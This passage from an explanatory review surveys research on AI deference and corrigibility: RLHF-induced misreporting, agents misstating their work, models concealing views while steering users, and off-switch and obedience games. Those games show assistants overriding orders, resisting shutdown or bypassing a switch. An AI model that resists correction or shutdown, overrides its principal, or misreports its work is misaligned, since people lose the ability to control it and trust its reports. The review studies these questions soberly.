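A more practical remedy is to account for what evaluators believe when they give feedback, as the assistant did with the principal's trust in the timetable. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong policy. When they added the evaluator's beliefs about missing log messages to the training method, it learned the best policy in three of the four cases. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was still consistent with more than one reward function.

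Learning what real evaluators believe is harder. In one case, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes to model an evaluator's belief by the features she thinks the behaviour has, such as a successful grasp. It acknowledges that nobody can specify her full set of features.

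Later work suggests that the problem goes beyond missing logs. *RLHS* (2025) argues that it arises whenever people are very uncertain, including about what will happen after they give their rating, and proposes collecting feedback in hindsight. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's replies got the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, an increase of 48%. On a marketplace test, the model also made more unverified claims after RLHF and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

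When agents work out of sight, people can miss more of what they do. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of failures and found that 10.3% involved an agent misstating what it had done. In one, an agent reported updating 15 files but had left one unchanged. Because these are complaints, they don't show how often agents misstate their work, and some of the misstatements may be honest mistakes rather than habits learned from feedback. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, reduced deception in small models by training them alongside a monitor that checked the full record of their actions.

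### Advice that leans toward the model's own view

A model's own opinions can also affect what it tells people. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions on subjects from student debt to the choice of programming tools. They first made each model pick a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side or to help a user who leaned toward one side think the question through.

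Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the tested model's own side. Suppose a reply scores +3 when the user leans toward the model's side and −1 when the user leans away. The average, 1, measures how much the model's own view influences its replies, and half the difference, 2, measures how much they follow the user's.

All six models could argue either side almost equally well, but they differed when users wanted help deciding. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own view more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies. When they had to choose, however, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%.

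Pradhan and colleagues then examined conversations where the user had been asked the question and wanted help thinking about it. The models gave one-sided criticism of the user's position in 46% of replies when they had picked the other side, and in 16% when they had picked the same side. The table shows how often each model criticised one-sidedly, and how often it then acknowledged having its own view.

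| Model | Replies with one-sided criticism of the user's position | Share of those that disclosed the model's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |
| All six | 31% | 15% |

Criticism can be what a user needs, and an honest human adviser would also object more often to positions she thought were wrong. But in 85% of the critical replies, the user had no way of knowing that the model held a view on the question. OpenAI has said its models should avoid steering users with an agenda, but a user who sees only one reply can't check whether the model is steering them.

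Pradhan and colleagues also looked for the hidden opinion directly in the three open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Ministral followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier reading its internal activity identified the side the model had picked with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. When they pushed that activity in the opposite direction, the advice reversed in two of the three models. The same push barely changed the models' ability to argue an assigned side.

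The study has no human ratings to check the scores against, and it used only one wording for each kind of conversation. Its questions also have no correct answer, so it doesn't show that models misreport facts. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) also found evidence of misreporting. In one test, a user asks how many spots there are on all living giraffes and adds that a good cause will get a donation if the estimate is 40 million or less. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate several times until it reached 36 million, repeatedly describing the estimate as honest in its reasoning.

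Betley and colleagues also asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, as a user might before investing in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, its developer, than when it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, since they developed most of the tests on Claude models and many of the biases are small. But a principal who relies on an assistant for facts she can't check would have trouble detecting even a large bias.

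Pradhan and colleagues want models to disclose when their own position is shaping their advice. They don't expect disclosure to cancel the effect, because earlier research found that warning people about a model's tendency to flatter changed their opinion of the model but did not reliably reduce its influence on them.

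## Following orders or following the inferred goal

When the assistant has no time to ask or explain, it has to choose between carrying out the principal's order and doing what it thinks she really wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares the two policies in a game where the principal gives an order every round and the assistant decides whether to follow it.

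Each action in the game has a list of features, such as a journey's length and price. The goal θ is a list of weights, and an action's reward is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Both sides see the features, but only the principal knows the weights. The assistant never sees the reward, so it can learn θ only from her orders, and she sometimes orders the wrong thing. Milli and colleagues measure two things:

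obedience = the probability that the assistant does what she ordered

autonomy advantage = the expected value of (reward of what it does − reward of what she ordered)

A blindly obedient assistant has an obedience of 100% and an advantage of zero, because an assistant can only do better than the principal's orders by disobeying some of them.

### Why a correct model does at least as well

Suppose the assistant starts from the right prior and knows how likely the principal is to make each mistake. After an order, it updates its belief about θ, works out the expected reward of every action, including the ordered one, and takes the action with the highest. That action's expected reward is at least as high as the ordered action's. This holds after any series of orders, so the autonomy advantage is never negative. The guarantee is only about averages, and the assistant will still sometimes override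 an order that was right.

If the principal never makes mistakes, her order rules out every goal under which another action would have been better. The ordered action is best under every remaining goal, so it is also best on average, and the assistant obeys. If she does make mistakes, the assistant will eventually learn her goal and start correcting her mistakes, as long as its prior gave that goal some probability and her way of choosing stays the same. Always obeying is therefore the best policy only if the principal is perfectly rational.

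"Rational" here means that she always orders what is best in the actual situation. The principal who orders the diverted train is not rational in this sense, although she reasoned well from what she knew. Her mistake also differs from those in the game, which are random, because a false belief can produce the same wrong order every time.

### Obedience falls as the assistant learns

Suppose a principal always wants a window seat but orders by seat number and misreads the seating plan on one trip in five. The right kind of seat is worth 1 and the wrong kind 0. The assistant knows which seats are by a window, and at first thinks she is equally likely to want a window or an aisle. It does best by booking whichever kind she has ordered more often. The table compares her with someone who misreads the plan on two trips in five.

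| Orders heard, including today's | Obedience, one error in five | Advantage | Obedience, two errors in five | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.10 | 76% | 0.05 |
| 11 | 80% | 0.19 | 65% | 0.15 |
| 51 | 80% | 0.20 | 60% | 0.33 |

The assistant obeys the first order because it has no other evidence of what the principal wants. By the 51st order, it has a good idea of what each principal wants and mostly obeys only orders that match.

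The less careful principal can eventually gain more, 0.4 per trip compared with 0.2. But her orders are poorer evidence of her goal, so the assistant learns more slowly from them. After three orders, it has achieved about an eighth of the possible gain for her and nearly half for the more careful principal. Milli and colleagues prove that, as the assistant learns the goal, its advantage approaches the maximum and its obedience approaches the share of orders that are right. Their simulations also show larger but slower gains with less rational principals.

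### An order that no goal explains

These results assume that the assistant's list of possible goals includes the real one. In an example from Milli and colleagues, three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so with weights θ₁ and θ₂ their rewards are −(θ₁ + θ₂), 0 and θ₁ + θ₂. The third action is best if the sum of the weights is positive, the first is best if it is negative, and all three tie if it is zero. An assistant that acts on its estimate of θ will therefore never choose the middle action except in a tie, even if the principal orders it.

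The middle order can make sense when the principal cares about something the assistant's model leaves out. Suppose the three actions are selling some shares, holding them and buying more, and the features are dividends and risk. The principal's weights are 1.5 for dividends and −1 for risk, so buying seems to be worth 0.5 and selling −0.5. But she also dislikes the trading fee, which the model omits and which lowers the value of any trade by 1. Buying is therefore worth −0.5 to her, selling −1.5 and holding 0, so she orders the assistant to hold.

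An assistant that has learned to favour buying will buy even if the principal orders it to hold, and repeating the order may not stop it. If the assistant assumes she is Boltzmann-rational, "hold" is equally likely whether she slightly favours buying or slightly favours selling. A repeated order therefore suggests that she cares little either way, but a small preference for buying is still enough to make the assistant buy.

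### Which errors in the model matter

In their simulations of wrong models, Milli and colleagues used an assistant that acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, the weights that make the principal's orders so far most probable. This estimate ignores the prior. Each round offered ten actions, and the real goal normally had ten features.

When the model lacked some of the features, the assistant obeyed less than it should have, and its advantage could be negative, meaning the principal would have been better off with blind obedience. When the model had extra features, the assistant obeyed more than it would have with the right model, because it had more ways to make sense of an order. Its advantage stayed positive and approached the maximum as it learned that the extra features didn't matter. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too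 few.

A wrong estimate of the principal's rationality did not change the maximum-likelihood assistant's actions. If it thinks she is twice as noisy as she is, it doubles all the estimated weights, which leaves the best action unchanged. A wrong estimate can change the actions of an assistant that uses a prior. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants an aisle seat, and she orders a window. If it thinks four in five of her orders are right, the probability that she wants a window rises from 30% to 63%, and the assistant obeys. If it thinks only three in five are right, the probability rises to 39%, and the assistant books the aisle.

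Skalse and Abate also found that if the learner knows a Boltzmann-rational person's complete behaviour, it can misjudge how noisy her choices are without harming the inferred reward. But they proved that even a tiny error about how much she discounts the future, or about what she thinks her actions lead to (as with the diverted train), can ruin the inferred reward. With either error, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike and 0.5 means that they have almost nothing in common. These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling some out in advance might help.

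### Checking whether the model fits

Before relying on its model, an assistant can test it by checking whether it would follow the principal's first order. Milli and colleagues prove that a maximum-likelihood assistant will follow that order whenever some goal in its model makes the order best, provided the model allows large enough weights. If the assistant wouldn't follow the order, no goal in its model explains the order.

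Their assistant obeys the first ten orders whatever they are. It then checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had heard no others. If it would have followed nearly all of them, it starts acting on its own estimate of the goal. Otherwise, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this assistant did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. In the shares example, "hold" would fail the check, but the assistant would miss the problem if her first ten orders were all to buy or sell.

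In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot estimate a person's goal together with β, a measure of how reliably she chooses. If β is low for every goal the robot considers, none of them explains what she did. They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. When people steered around a laptop, a feature in the robot's model, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When they kept the cup away from their bodies, which wasn't in the model, its confidence was low. But from another starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded that the goal was to avoid the laptop.

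Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models become richer, because a rich model can explain almost any single action. Following the advice to include superfluous features makes the assistant more obedient, but it may therefore also make a missing feature harder to detect.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that compares a person's demonstrations to find features she hasn't taught clearly. If every demonstration keeps a cup upright, she probably cares about that. If the cup's height varies a lot, the robot says it is unsure about height and asks for demonstrations that address it. In simulation and in a study with a real robot, this method recovered people's goals significantly better than random requests did. However, the robot can only measure variation in features it already has.

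These checks don't distinguish a gap in the assistant's model from a mistake by the principal. Suppose the assistant considers only goals for which arriving earlier is better. If the principal often orders diverted trains because she hasn't seen the notices, her orders fail the ten-order check, and the assistant obeys her from then on, even though she needs correcting. If the assistant also considers goals that include a preference for particular trains, her orders pass, and it may infer a goal she doesn't have.

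### Carey's faulty assistants

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that an assistant whose deference depends on its model may stop deferring just when the model is wrong. In his main example, the assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50. The principal knows which value is correct, while the assistant considers both equally likely.

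In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the assistant values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This is at least 2 whatever θ is, and the assistant takes the risky action whatever the principal orders. She loses 50 in the 5% of cases where the program is faulty and θ is 1. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average result is:

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

Letting the principal order a shutdown, which is worth 0, doesn't help if the assistant decides whether to obey, because the faulty version expects a better outcome from continuing. Carey then has the programmers hard-code obedience to that one command. The principal can order the safe action first, then order a shutdown if the assistant ignores her. The outcome is worth 1 with a working assistant and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

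However, the faulty assistant will avoid the point where the principal could shut it down if it can. A large reward for shutting down would make working assistants shut down too. Giving the assistant exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works only if avoiding the shutdown command reduces its reward. If avoiding the command increases its reward even slightly, the faulty assistant will avoid it.

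The guarantee from Milli and colleagues doesn't apply here because the assistant's model is wrong. Their ten-order check can also miss a bug. If the program confuses a good action with a bad one and always carries out the bad one, it will still predict the principal's orders perfectly and pass the check.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is a strength or a flaw that such assistants treat a shutdown command as evidence about what people want. One reply to Carey is that any method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly. He answers that people need a shutdown command most when other safeguards have failed, so the command should depend on as little of the program as possible, ideally on a small module that engineers can verify. This is a good reason to hard-code a few emergency commands, but a much weaker reason to hard-code obedience to every travel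 booking instruction, since overriding one may keep the principal from missing a meeting and a mistake usually does little harm.

### Fully updated deference

Another objection applies even if the program has no bugs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that uncertainty about the goal gives an AI system a reason to learn from people, but no lasting reason to defer to them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) explains this "problem of fully updated deference" and reports Yudkowsky's exchange about it with Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games.

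In its example, a system thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and people rush to switch it off, so it rules out blue paperclips. The other two possibilities are equally likely, and people who want one place no value on the other. Guessing, or making half of each, would achieve 50% of the possible value on average. If people would achieve 60% by themselves, the system does better by letting them switch it off.

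But the assistant would do better still by staying on, finding out which of the two they want, and making only that. Once it has learned everything worth learning, it acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible, and people's objections no longer change its mind. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to resist being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that uncertainty can lead a robot to let a human switch it off, but it doesn't address this problem, because the robot in its model can learn about the goal only from whether the human presses the switch.

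The seat bookings are a mild version of the same problem. By the 51st order, the assistant overrides the less careful principal on about two trips in five. She will be glad of this while she wants a window. But if she starts to prefer the aisle and the assistant assumes her goal never changes, it will need roughly another 51 orders to revise its view of what she wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves a related result. In its model, deferring is always optimal if the human is rational and the robot is uncertain about her goal, but never optimal if she makes mistakes and the robot is certain of it.

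Russell replies that a system can become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior ruled out the right one. He adds that if the prior excludes the true goal but includes one that is 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value, probably far more than they could achieve on their own. While the system is unsure whether people would approve of an action, it does better to announce the action and let people stop it.

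Yudkowsky answers that the system will stop learning when gathering more evidence isn't worth it, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that, under any learning rule people can state today, the average of the remaining goals would be disastrously far from what people want. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether the system could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

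Milli and colleagues' simulations give Russell some support, since superfluous features did little harm, so designers can allow for many possible concerns. But the assistant that ignored trading fees was right about two of the principal's three concerns and still chose the wrong action. Russell's 99.9% is reassuring only if "0.1% different" refers to how good the results are, which is hard to check before the system acts. An assistant can also resist correction without having ruled out the right goal, as the literal assistant did in the block game from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

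Some later work does not rely on uncertainty to produce deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that, for a broad class of problems, no single reward function can meet all five criteria in a standard definition of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and shutdown). Nayebi instead gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority. Deference comes first, followed by keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and finally the task itself, so no reward for the task can outweigh the other objectives. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) also builds acceptance of changes and shutdown into the agent's goal.

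*Human Control* (2023) defines obedience directly, as shutting down with certainty when the human requests it. It points out that an agent could meet this definition and still avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that the human has no reason to request it.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* keeps the original approach and examines its assumptions. It finds that an assistant may stop deferring if the game repeats, the human makes mistakes, or giving feedback is a burden for her. It also finds behaviour close to deference that might still prevent the worst outcomes, and suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

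### Strong and weak orders

An order is strong evidence of the principal's goal if she would be much more likely to give it under one goal than under another. Her usual order for the 9:00 doesn't meet this condition.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds that decisions people make under uncertainty can reveal more about their preferences than obvious ones. Suppose the principal is going to the meeting, and the assistant knows that arriving on time by train is worth 4 to her and missing the meeting is worth 0. If she takes the train when there is no risk of a diversion, the assistant learns only that the coach is worth less than 4 to her. If she knows the risk, and takes the train at a 20% risk but the coach at a 30% risk, the assistant learns that the coach is worth between 2.8 and 3.2.

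What her order reveals about her goal also depends on the options she had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She doesn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations of five kinds of error about the available options, the median loss was zero for every kind. The worst losses came when the robot wrongly thought the person could choose the best option and also didn't know about some options the person did have. In extreme cases, the robot inferred the opposite of the person's real goal. Similarly, if the booking page listed only the 9:00, her order is no evidence of how she feels about the coach.

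An order is much stronger evidence of what she wants once she has seen the relevant facts. In the earlier calculation, where the assistant thought she probably trusted the timetable, there was still a 78.5% probability that she wanted to arrive by noon after she ordered the diverted train. Suppose the assistant now shows her the notice and she replies, "Book it anyway." She would say this nine times in ten if she wants to ride that train, but only one time in ten, by mistake, if she wants to arrive by noon.

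P(noon | second order) = (0.785 × 0.1) / (0.785 × 0.1 + 0.215 × 0.9) ≈ 29%

This is well below the 57% at which the coach becomes the better booking, so the assistant should book the 9:00. If its model had included no goal that involved riding that train, the assistant would have treated her reply as another slip and booked the coach. An assistant that can't be sure its list of goals is complete therefore has another reason to obey an order she repeats after seeing the facts, because she may have a goal that isn't on the list.

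## Who should decide when both sides hold information

An assistant can leave the decision to the principal by showing her the diversion notice and booking whatever she orders, or it can book the coach on its own judgement. Which is better depends on what each knows that the other doesn't. Theorists have mostly studied this question through a stark case in which a machine can either let a person switch it off or prevent her from doing so.

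### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the assistant is considering an action worth U to the principal. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the assistant off. The game treats acting at once and disabling the switch as the same move, since she has no say in either case. The assistant wants whatever is best for her but, unlike her, has only probabilities for U.

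A rational principal allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Without her, the assistant has to make one choice to cover all the cases it can't tell apart. The gain from waiting is therefore:

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average over the assistant's beliefs. If the average of U is positive, the assistant would have acted without waiting, so waiting removes the cases where U is negative. If the average is negative, it would have done nothing, so waiting adds the cases where U is positive. The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the assistant thinks U could have either sign.

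*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through Stuart Russell's example of an assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel. The booking's value lies within a range, and every value in that range is equally likely.

| Assistant's belief about U | Book at once | Wait for her decision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 10 | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 8 |
| Between −10 and 90 | 40 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 | 0.5 |

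In the second row, the assistant is already 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Waiting is still better, but only just.

The argument works because her choice depends on U. If lightning hit the switch instead, the assistant would learn nothing about the action, and waiting for the lightning would only risk losing something good.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) uses a similar idea to answer two theorems by Thornley. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the theorems show that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and try to get it pressed if it prefers the opposite. They also show that useful agents will often have one of these preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* replies that the theorems describe unconditional preferences, whereas a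 request to shut down is a credible signal that changes what the agent expects to happen if it carries on. An agent that cares about people's preferences is therefore unlikely to be indifferent to dodging the request. The paper adds that assuming an agent doesn't care would need its own defence.

### When the principal errs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch, because the car is nearly certain what it should do and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong.

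To see what the assistant has to compare, suppose an action is worth either v or −v. The assistant thinks it is worth v with probability p, which is above one half, and the principal judges it correctly with probability q.

Acting at once: pv − (1 − p)v = (2p − 1)v

Waiting: pqv − (1 − p)(1 − q)v = (p + q − 1)v

The assistant should leave the decision to the principal only if she is right more often than it would be (q > p). An assistant that would be right 80% of the time should wait for a principal who is right 90% of the time, but not for one who is right 70% of the time.

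Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a principal who errs more often when less is at stake, as in the Boltzmann model. They assume that the assistant's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prove that:

gain = σ² × (average slope of her response) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the assistant's best guess)

The slope measures how much more likely she is to allow the action as its value rises. The second term is what the assistant would lose if she overruled it at random. Suppose μ = 1 and the principal has β = 1. If σ is 1, the gain is about −0.13, so the assistant should act without her. If σ is 2, the gain is about 0.21, so it should wait for her decision. She is equally unreliable in both cases, but the assistant has more to learn from her in the second.

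*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and the Boltzmann model. It finds that the assistant's choice depends on just five statistics, for any belief and any pattern of human error.

Designers could try to make the assistant defer more by making it less sure of the principal's preferences than its evidence warrants, but it would then serve her less well. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the principal did best when the assistant's uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

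### Neth's two objections

Neth doubts that AI agents will always value learning. The case for waiting resembles a 1967 theorem by I. J. Good, under which an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before a decision. Good assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

An agent that gives extra weight to its worst outcomes can prefer not to know something, because the evidence might mislead it. Many people are cautious in this way and may want their assistants to be too. Exact Bayesian updating is also NP-hard, so a real system can at best approximate it. Neth argues that any chance of updating wrongly, however small, leads to some situation in which the agent should refuse free information. This argument removes the guarantee that free information is always worth taking, but it doesn't establish how common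 such situations are or how much would be at stake in them.

The other objection is more practical. The assistant may mishear the principal, or she may lie about what she wants, even to herself. Suppose her answer is the opposite of her real preference with probability ε. For the assistant that is 90% sure about the hotel, waiting is now worth:

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This drops below 40, the value of booking at once, when ε exceeds about 1.2%. For the less certain assistant in the first row of the hotel table, the threshold is about 31%.

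At ε = 2%, the confident assistant could listen to her without deferring. If she says no, the probability that she would actually like the hotel falls from 90% to about 16%. But she would gain 45 on average if she likes it and lose only 5 if she doesn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8. Good's theorem applies to this assistant, so it never does worse by hearing her answer. The theorem doesn't cover deferring, which commits the assistant to acting on the answer.

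Neth accepts that an assistant with a reasonable prior is right to overrule an answer that is probably mistaken. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and now they have to specify the prior correctly instead. Russell's example of a high-stakes case is a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky orange forever. An assistant confident enough in the plan might carry it out without asking.

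Whether the assistant should wait depends heavily on its prior. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if people like it and −500 if they don't. An assistant that puts a 1% chance on the bad outcome should wait for people's answers even if they are wrong a third of the time. If it puts the chance at one in a million, it should go ahead once the error rate of those answers exceeds 0.005%. A possible disaster therefore gives the assistant a strong reason to ask only if it considers the disaster likely enough, which is the difficulty Neth has in mind. The previous section's problems of misspecified models and fully updated deference also arise here.

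Neth concludes that proofs of deference show very little under weak assumptions about how AI agents reason, and that the interesting guarantees they give under strong assumptions may not apply to real systems.

### Learning her preferences before the choice

The original game takes the assistant's uncertainty as given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a step in which the principal, who knows her own tastes, sends the assistant a message about them by choosing between pairs of options. For example, she might prefer a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The assistant uses these choices to estimate how much she would like a new recipe, then cooks it, sticks with her usual one or lets her decide.

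Benavoli and colleagues first proved in this model that an assistant should never defer to a principal who makes mistakes if it is certain of her tastes. Even an uncertain assistant may do better to act than to defer.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant received 30 noisy preferences. One version kept only its best estimate of the principal's tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, and never deferred. Three versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and their results differed little even though some used much rougher approximations. They therefore advise against building assistants on models that can't represent uncertainty. Their proofs assume that both sides know the prior from which the principal's tastes come, which they admit is unlikely in practice.

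If messages burden the principal, an assistant that is certain of her tastes never defers to her, even when she is perfectly rational, because it expects asking to burden her and bring no benefit.

Their follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describes a problem with how developers collect preferences. People comparing two answers from a language model usually have to pick one, even if they can't rank them. Such a person may pick differently on another day, and an assistant that assumes she can always rank the options will conclude that she is unreliable. It then has less reason to defer to her, although she made no mistake. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would avoid this false inference.

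### When each side sees something different

Nobody knows U in the train example, unlike in the off-switch game, where the principal knows it. Here U depends on both the principal's goal and the notice. Suppose the railway has diverted the 9:00, and the assistant is considering replacing it with the coach. The change is worth 3 if she is going for the meeting and −4 if she is going for the colleague. The assistant thinks there is a 75% chance that she is going for the meeting.

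| Who decides | Going for the meeting | Going for the colleague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant, which switches to the coach | 3 | −4 | 1.25 |
| The principal, after seeing the notice | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |
| The principal, without seeing the notice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, she turns down the coach whatever her goal is, because she thinks the train is better. She chooses rationally, but asking her permission without telling her why is worse than not asking.

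She could still do better if she knew how the assistant behaved. If it suggests the coach only when something has gone wrong with the train, she can infer from the suggestion that there is a problem. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies games of this kind, in which each side has its own information and the assistant's decision to wait can convey information.

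In their main example, the principal wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| Her version | Legacy code (made for 1.0) | Modern code (made for 2.0) |
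|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Legacy code fails harmlessly on the new system, but modern code crashes the old one.

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide from her version alone. On version 1.0, running the code would average (3 − 5) / 2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it would average (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so she agrees. The overall average is 1.

The best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking, where the worst result is −1, and to wait for her decision on modern code, where the worst result is −5. Legacy code then averages (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. With modern code, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5. The policy averages 7/4 overall.

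In this version of the game, an assistant that always let the principal use the off switch would serve her worse than one that sometimes didn't, even though they share the same aim and she never makes a mistake. This can't happen in the original game, where a rational principal already knows everything relevant.

### The limiting cases

Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can decide alone. If the assistant has no useful information of its own, there is at least one best pair of policies in which it always waits for the principal. If the principal has no useful information of its own, there is at least one in which the assistant never waits. The result holds even if the deciding side doesn't know the whole situation.

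The same applies if one side can tell the other everything it has seen. In the file example, the assistant only has to say "legacy" or "modern" for the principal to choose correctly every time. They then average (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the assistant can always wait for her to decide. She could instead tell the assistant her version and let it decide, which also averages 2.

The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer that the principal decide once information flows freely. The case for letting her decide has to rest on which information is easier to share. A version number or a railway notice fits in a sentence, but her goal may not, and the off-switch game assumes that she can't write it down correctly. It will usually be easier to give her the facts than to explain fully to the assistant what she cares about.

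### Why informing her can reduce deference

Telling the principal more does not always make the assistant wait more often, as another version of the file game shows. One might expect it to, because the assistant always waits for a principal who knows more and never needs to wait for one who knows less. An earlier version of the paper, *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), calls this expectation the "monotonic" intuition.

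The principal's computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| Her version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. The assistant does best by always waiting. She refuses if the digit is 1 and agrees if it is 2, for an average of (3 + 3) / 6 = 1. If the assistant ran type A without asking, the average would drop to 5/6.

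Suppose she can see the whole version number. The assistant does best by running type A without asking and waiting only with type B. She then refuses on 1.0 and agrees on the other two versions. Type A contributes 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 and type B contributes 3 + 3 = 6, so the average is 8/6, or 4/3. If the assistant had waited every time, the average would have been 7/6.

The principal's extra knowledge lets her identify the one case where type B code does serious damage. But the rule that suits type B is wrong for type A on both older versions, because it blocks type A code on 1.0, where that code works, and allows it on 1.1, where it fails. If she can't tell which type she is approving, the assistant does better not to send her type A code.

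Garber and colleagues find similar effects when they give the assistant less information, let it send more messages, or let the principal send fewer. Each change makes the assistant wait less often in at least one game. However, more information or communication never lowers the payoff if both sides play optimally.

That condition is demanding, because she has to consider what she can infer from the assistant's decision to ask. Garber and colleagues also consider a principal who ignores this and decides only from what she can see. In both file games, the assistant behaves the same way with this principal, so the odd results don't depend on her drawing inferences from its requests. But with such a principal, extra information can lower the payoff, because she may act on it in a way that fits badly with what the assistant knows, as an uninformed veto would in the train example.

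### What these results recommend

Garber and colleagues want designers to know when an assistant has a reason to avoid the off switch, whether or not avoiding it would be good. They don't recommend that assistants evade shutdown, or that designers keep people ignorant to make assistants more deferential. In their model, an assistant avoids the switch only when doing so raises the principal's payoff. They still see a reason to worry, because that payoff may leave out some of what she cares about. An assistant that bypasses her to gain 3/4 of a point may be sacrificing something the payoffs omit, such as her wish to approve anything that deletes files.

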